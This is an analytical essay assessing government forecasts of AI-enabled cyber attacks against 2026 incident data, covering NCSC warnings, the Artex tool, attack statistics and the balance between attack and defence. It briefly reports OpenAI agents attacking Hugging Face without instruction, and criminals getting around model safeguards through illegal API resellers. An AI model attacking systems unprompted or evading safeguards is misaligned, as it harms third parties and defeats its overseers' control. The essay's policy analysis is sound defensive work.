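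In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* dropped the assumption and warned that technical surprise was likely. One of its new forecasts proved very accurate. It predicted that skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on AI models and on commercial security-testing tools, and sell the results as a service. By November 2026, Martin reports, the NCSC was attributing attackers' lower costs largely to testing software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models.

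The 2025 forecast about automation is harder to judge. The NCSC wrote that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to, which arguably proved the forecast wrong, although no criminal or spy was behind the attack. Even a clear failure would not count heavily against the agency, because British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" to mean a probability of about 25–35%.

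| NCSC forecast | Made in | Probability | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks by early 2026 | January 2024 | 95% or more | Plausible, but nobody has measured AI's share |
| Attackers make more advanced use of AI before 2025 | January 2024 | 25–35% | No well-documented case |
| Criminals get around safeguards and sell AI hacking tools by 2027 | May 2025 | 80–90% | Has largely happened |
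| Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | May 2025 | 25–35% | Happened by accident at OpenAI; no confirmed case by an attacker |
| AI-powered malware features in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028 | November 2026 | 80–90% | Open |
| China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | November 2026 | 80–90% | Open |

### The warnings of 2026

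Official warnings became more urgent after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) relayed reports that such models could cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an attack on it from months to hours. Six days later, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, called the model "a clear escalation in capability" in a letter to operators of essential services, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026). The letter based this on AISI's evaluation, which it summarised as finding the model "incrementally more capable" of exploiting flaws than earlier ones. Both descriptions are defensible, since small steps in quick succession add up, but they would give a company's board quite different impressions.

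The NCSC issued guidance the same month. According to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, it was based on the premise that AI models would increasingly find weaknesses in poorly secured systems, whether defenders or attackers ran the models. ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* quotes a stronger statement from Horne: "We know our adversaries will increasingly apply AI tooling." Horne is claiming to know this, so his statement can turn out to be false, unlike a planning assumption.

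NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), dated 18 June, tells organisations to "assume that they will be compromised". The agency's reasons are that zero-days are hard to prevent or detect, and that AI leaves less time to install a fix after a flaw is made public. This advice, like any planning assumption, should be judged by the burden it puts on organisations. The agency recommends monitoring networks for suspicious behaviour and having a good plan for responding to an incident. Security specialists advised both long before they worried about AI, and both are worth having even if AI adds little to the danger.

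Four days later, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They did not specify how many months, or what would count as a transformation. Three months later, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Five months after the statement, the NCSC reported its "marked rise". The agencies were right that change would come quickly, but attacks have so far changed less than the models have. A year, ending in June 2027, would be a fair deadline for the rest of the claim.

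The joint statement by five countries is closer to one opinion that several governments found persuasive than to five independent confirmations, because the agencies share intelligence and Horne was one of the signatories.

In August, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system for the G20 countries, voiced similar concerns. Yong (2026), in *When machines attack*, a September paper from the Bank for International Settlements, calls frontier models a game changer because they reduce the expertise, time and money that a sophisticated attack requires. Yong also sees significant opportunities for defenders. Yong's assessment is about what the models can do, so a bank supervisor would still need to know how likely attackers are to succeed and whether one breach could spread to other banks.

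The latest warning is the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December, the day AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency's main judgement that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. The agency added that the AISI result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. "A proportion" could be 2% or 60%, so it will be hard to tell whether the agency's judgement was right.

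In the December post, the NCSC also says it expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a lag of four to six months would put this between January and March 2027. The agency also warned that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date, which would include its own May 2025 forecast, meant to hold until 2027.

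### Attacks by people using AI

On 22 October 2026, the European Commission detected what its spokesman Thomas Regnier called an "AI-generated cybercampaign", according to *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026). *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. Some of the disruption occurred because the Commission took several services offline as a precaution. Regnier said investigators had found no sign of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

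*AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes the attack as the first with an AI tool that the European Union had reported. The Commission had already disclosed two other cyber incidents that year, which officials have not linked to this one, so attackers evidently had other ways in.

The tool was reportedly Artex, a free program released in July that directs commercial AI models to find and exploit flaws. By mid-November, the FBI was warning that criminals and states were using it to breach government agencies and dozens of critical sectors worldwide. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The NCSC has named five similar programs. Some of the attacks it has seen caused downtime, while others gave the attackers access they could use later, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber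 Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

Nearly all these attackers used weaknesses that defenders already knew about. The main exception is a campaign that Google disrupted in the first half of 2026, which Expert Insights describes as the first to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI. This case shows that attackers can use AI to develop such exploits, but defenders can't estimate from one case how often to expect it.

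Britain's overall figures are more reassuring. According to Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and gave support in 337 cases. It rated 80 as nationally significant, down from 204 in the previous year's review. If the agency classified incidents the same way both times, serious attacks fell by about 60% in a year when AI models became much better at hacking.

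Sceptics can fairly cite that fall, but the NCSC's reporting year ended on 31 August, just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks began. The numbers are also too small to show a moderate change quickly. At 80 nationally significant incidents a year, the monthly average is about seven, and chance alone would produce 11 or more in about 8% of months. If AI increased the true rate by 30%, officials would probably need about a year of data to be reasonably sure of it.

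Counts of exploited flaws have similar limits. SQ Magazine cites Google's count of 75 zero-days exploited in 2024. That figure predates Claude Mythos Preview and the attack tools of 2026. The US government added seven flaws to its list of exploited flaws on 13 April 2026 and eight on 20 April, but two batches are too few to show a trend.

Warnings about the speed of attacks also use different measures, so a company could meet the deadline implied by one and miss the others. In 2025 the NCSC said that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days, a figure companies need when deciding how fast to install fixes. Singapore's "months to hours" refers to the time it takes to find a flaw and build an attack. The FBI's three hours is the time a security team might have to notice an intruder.

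### Four assumptions in one warning

Warnings of widespread disruption from AI-enabled attacks usually assume that attackers have capable AI, that they will use it, that defences will not keep pace, and that many targets will fail at once. People who argue about such warnings often use evidence for one of these assumptions to draw conclusions about another.

Suppose an official puts the probability that attackers have the capability at 95%. Given that, there is a 95% chance that they use it to the full. If they do, there is a 50% chance that defences fall behind, and then a 10% chance that many important targets fail together. The probability of widespread disruption is:

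0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.045

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show where more evidence would help. If a test proved beyond doubt that attackers had the capability, the result would rise only from 4.5% to about 4.8%. If officials learned that simultaneous failure was twice as likely as they had thought, the result would double to 9%. Yet governments and AI companies have measured what models can do far more carefully than how failures spread.

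### Attackers have capable AI

This assumption is true for the kind of AI behind Artex. The NCSC says these AI agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn instantly from failure and cost little to run. But it also says the hacking tools they use give attackers nothing a typical attacker wouldn't already have.

There is much less evidence that attackers have anything like the ability AISI measured in December. OpenAI restricts access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, and AISI switched off the safeguards for its tests. An attacker would have to defeat those safeguards, steal the model or wait for an open-weight equivalent. If no open-weight model can solve AISI's hardest network by the end of 2027, that will suggest defenders have longer to prepare than the NCSC predicted.

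### Attackers will use it

Hostile states want to attack British infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports Horne's figure of 200 attacks in the first five months of 2026, and adds that hostile states carried out three-quarters of attacks on critical infrastructure over the past year. Some are willing to do real damage. According to Constantin, Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut off power to 500,000 people if it had worked.

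There is no longer much doubt that attackers will use AI, since criminals and states were using Artex widely within four months of its release. It is less clear that they will use AI to cause more damage than before. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for years has no reason to shut the ministry down, and an easily detected AI agent might get the spy caught.

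Investigators could test the stronger assumption by comparing the aims of attackers who use AI with those of attackers who don't. If AI tools became cheap and common but the number of destructive attacks stayed about the same, limited motive would be a good explanation. A war could quickly increase that number, though, because states may hold back their most disruptive attacks until they have a reason to use them.

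### Defences will not keep pace

The NCSC says that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly every incident it has seen. This supports both sides, because defences that work against current AI attacks already exist, but many organisations have not put them in place. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

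In its 2025 assessment, the agency predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI and a large number that do not. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027. A national average could therefore improve while the most exposed organisations became less safe. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a similar forecast from Horne, who said in June 2026 that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

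The number of successful attacks is a better measure of whether defences are falling behind than the number of attempts, because cheap tools encourage attackers to try more often. If attempts kept rising through 2027 while successful breaches stayed level or fell, defenders would be keeping up. The 200 state-linked attacks in five months are mildly encouraging, since the NCSC rated only 80 incidents of any kind as nationally significant in a year.

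### Many targets will fail at once

The number of attacks matters less here than whether the victims share a weakness. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of a serious breach in any year. If the breaches are independent, about ten occur each year, and a year with fifty is practically impossible. Now suppose that the only danger is a flaw in one program that all 1,000 use, and that each year there is a 1% chance that attackers exploit it against all of them. The average is still ten breaches a year, but in 99 years out of 100 there are none, and in the other year all 1,000 organisations are breached at once. A decade with no breaches would have about a 90% chance, so the incident record would provide very little evidence about this danger.

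A similar attack happened without AI in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself between computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. It used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

AI agents could make simultaneous attacks possible even without a shared flaw, because an attacker can run many copies. KBY Technologies gives a median cost of $168 for each time GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest network. At that price, attacking 10,000 company networks would cost about $1.7 million, which many governments could afford. But real networks have people watching them, and the NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable. The first victims could warn the rest, and a developer might notice thousands of similar jobs and cut off access, unless the attacker were using an open-weight model.

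This assumption would look weaker if automated tools kept spreading for another year or two and victims continued to fail one at a time, but a group of failures would not prove it. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that officials and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to hurried work on fixing flaws that AI had found.

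The failure of a single target can also seriously harm a country. Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from an attack in 2025. The NCSC said the attack was one reason Britain's economy grew only 0.1% in the third quarter of that year.

### Why exploitation did not rise with discovery

By early November 2026, attacks had not kept pace with the discovery of flaws. Several explanations are plausible, and they have different implications.

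Attackers may have needed time. Artex came out in July, and the NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. Reporting adds further delay. The Commission detected the attack against it on 22 October and confirmed it publicly four weeks later, after the news outlet POLITICO had reported it. But delay explains only part of the gap, because the attacks since September have mostly used old weaknesses, and there is still little sign that attackers are exploiting the many newly found ones.

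Poor detection is a weaker explanation. Current AI agents are noisy, so defenders should notice them more easily than they notice a careful human intruder. Investigators can also count an exploited flaw without knowing whether the attacker used AI. They could still have missed quiet attacks that used zero-days, in which case the record for 2026 will grow as victims discover old intrusions.

Faster patching may have helped. Many of the newly found flaws are known because defenders found and fixed them first. But attackers can also learn from every fix where the flaw was, so a fix protects only the organisations that install it. Suppose a company used to receive fixes for 200 flaws a month and took 30 days to install each one, which gave it 6,000 flaw-days of exposure a month. If AI raises the number of fixes to 1,000 a month, the company has to install each one within six days to keep its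 exposure the same. This helps explain why the NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours.

Sceptics should be most attracted to the explanation that attackers already had more software flaws than they needed. Researchers and software makers published more than 40,000 flaws in 2025, and the US government's list of exploited flaws grew by less than 1% of that number. A criminal who can already get in with a stolen password has little use for a thousand more flaws in the Linux kernel. But that surplus would not protect organisations for long if AI made it easy to turn each new fix into a working attack.

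Delay and attackers' lack of need for new flaws together probably explain most of the gap. If delay was the main reason, the number of recently fixed flaws that attackers exploit should rise during 2027. If attackers already have all the flaws they need, that number should stay fairly flat while attacks on old weaknesses keep increasing.

### The balance between attack and defence

The NCSC has published arguments for both sides of this question. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argues that attackers can make better use of AI than defenders for now. An attack either works or fails, and AI agents do well on tasks with a clear result. Defenders often cannot tell whether a measure worked. They also act on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh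 each action. Chismon cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones.

This argument is strong when applied to letting AI respond to attacks on its own, but weaker when applied to finding flaws, because a defender who finds one can usually confirm it as clearly as an attacker can. DROMOS, a British government project that uses AI to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks, was planned as a four-week pilot. Martin reports that officials expanded it and that it found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on similar uses, including strengthening systems before an attack and detecting threats.

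In its annual review, the NCSC said the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own or operate the systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The agency warned that this advantage was "not a given" and would require investment. The two positions are compatible because Chismon was writing about the short term, but the agency has not said when that period will end.

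There is a reasonable case that defenders will eventually at least keep up with attackers. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws that AI could find, and its developers add 100 new ones each year. If they use AI to find and fix half of all the flaws every year, 550 remain after one year and about 156 after four, and the number eventually settles near 100. Attackers with the same AI would have fewer flaws to find each year. The first few years are the most dangerous, because the program still has many flaws and each fix gives attackers a clue.

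The same calculation is discouraging for old systems. A hospital scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates would keep all its flaws while attackers got better at finding them. The Five Eyes agencies call such systems "strategic liabilities" and advise organisations to address them. In December the NCSC advised replacing internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor, or taking them offline.

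Zero Energy, the network that OpenAI's models solved in December, is a worrying case for the NCSC's view because it followed many good security practices and the NCSC had helped design it. But it had no security team, and much of the advantage the NCSC describes comes from what defenders do during an attack. AISI could test this view more directly by giving defenders the same models and letting them run the network while it is under attack.
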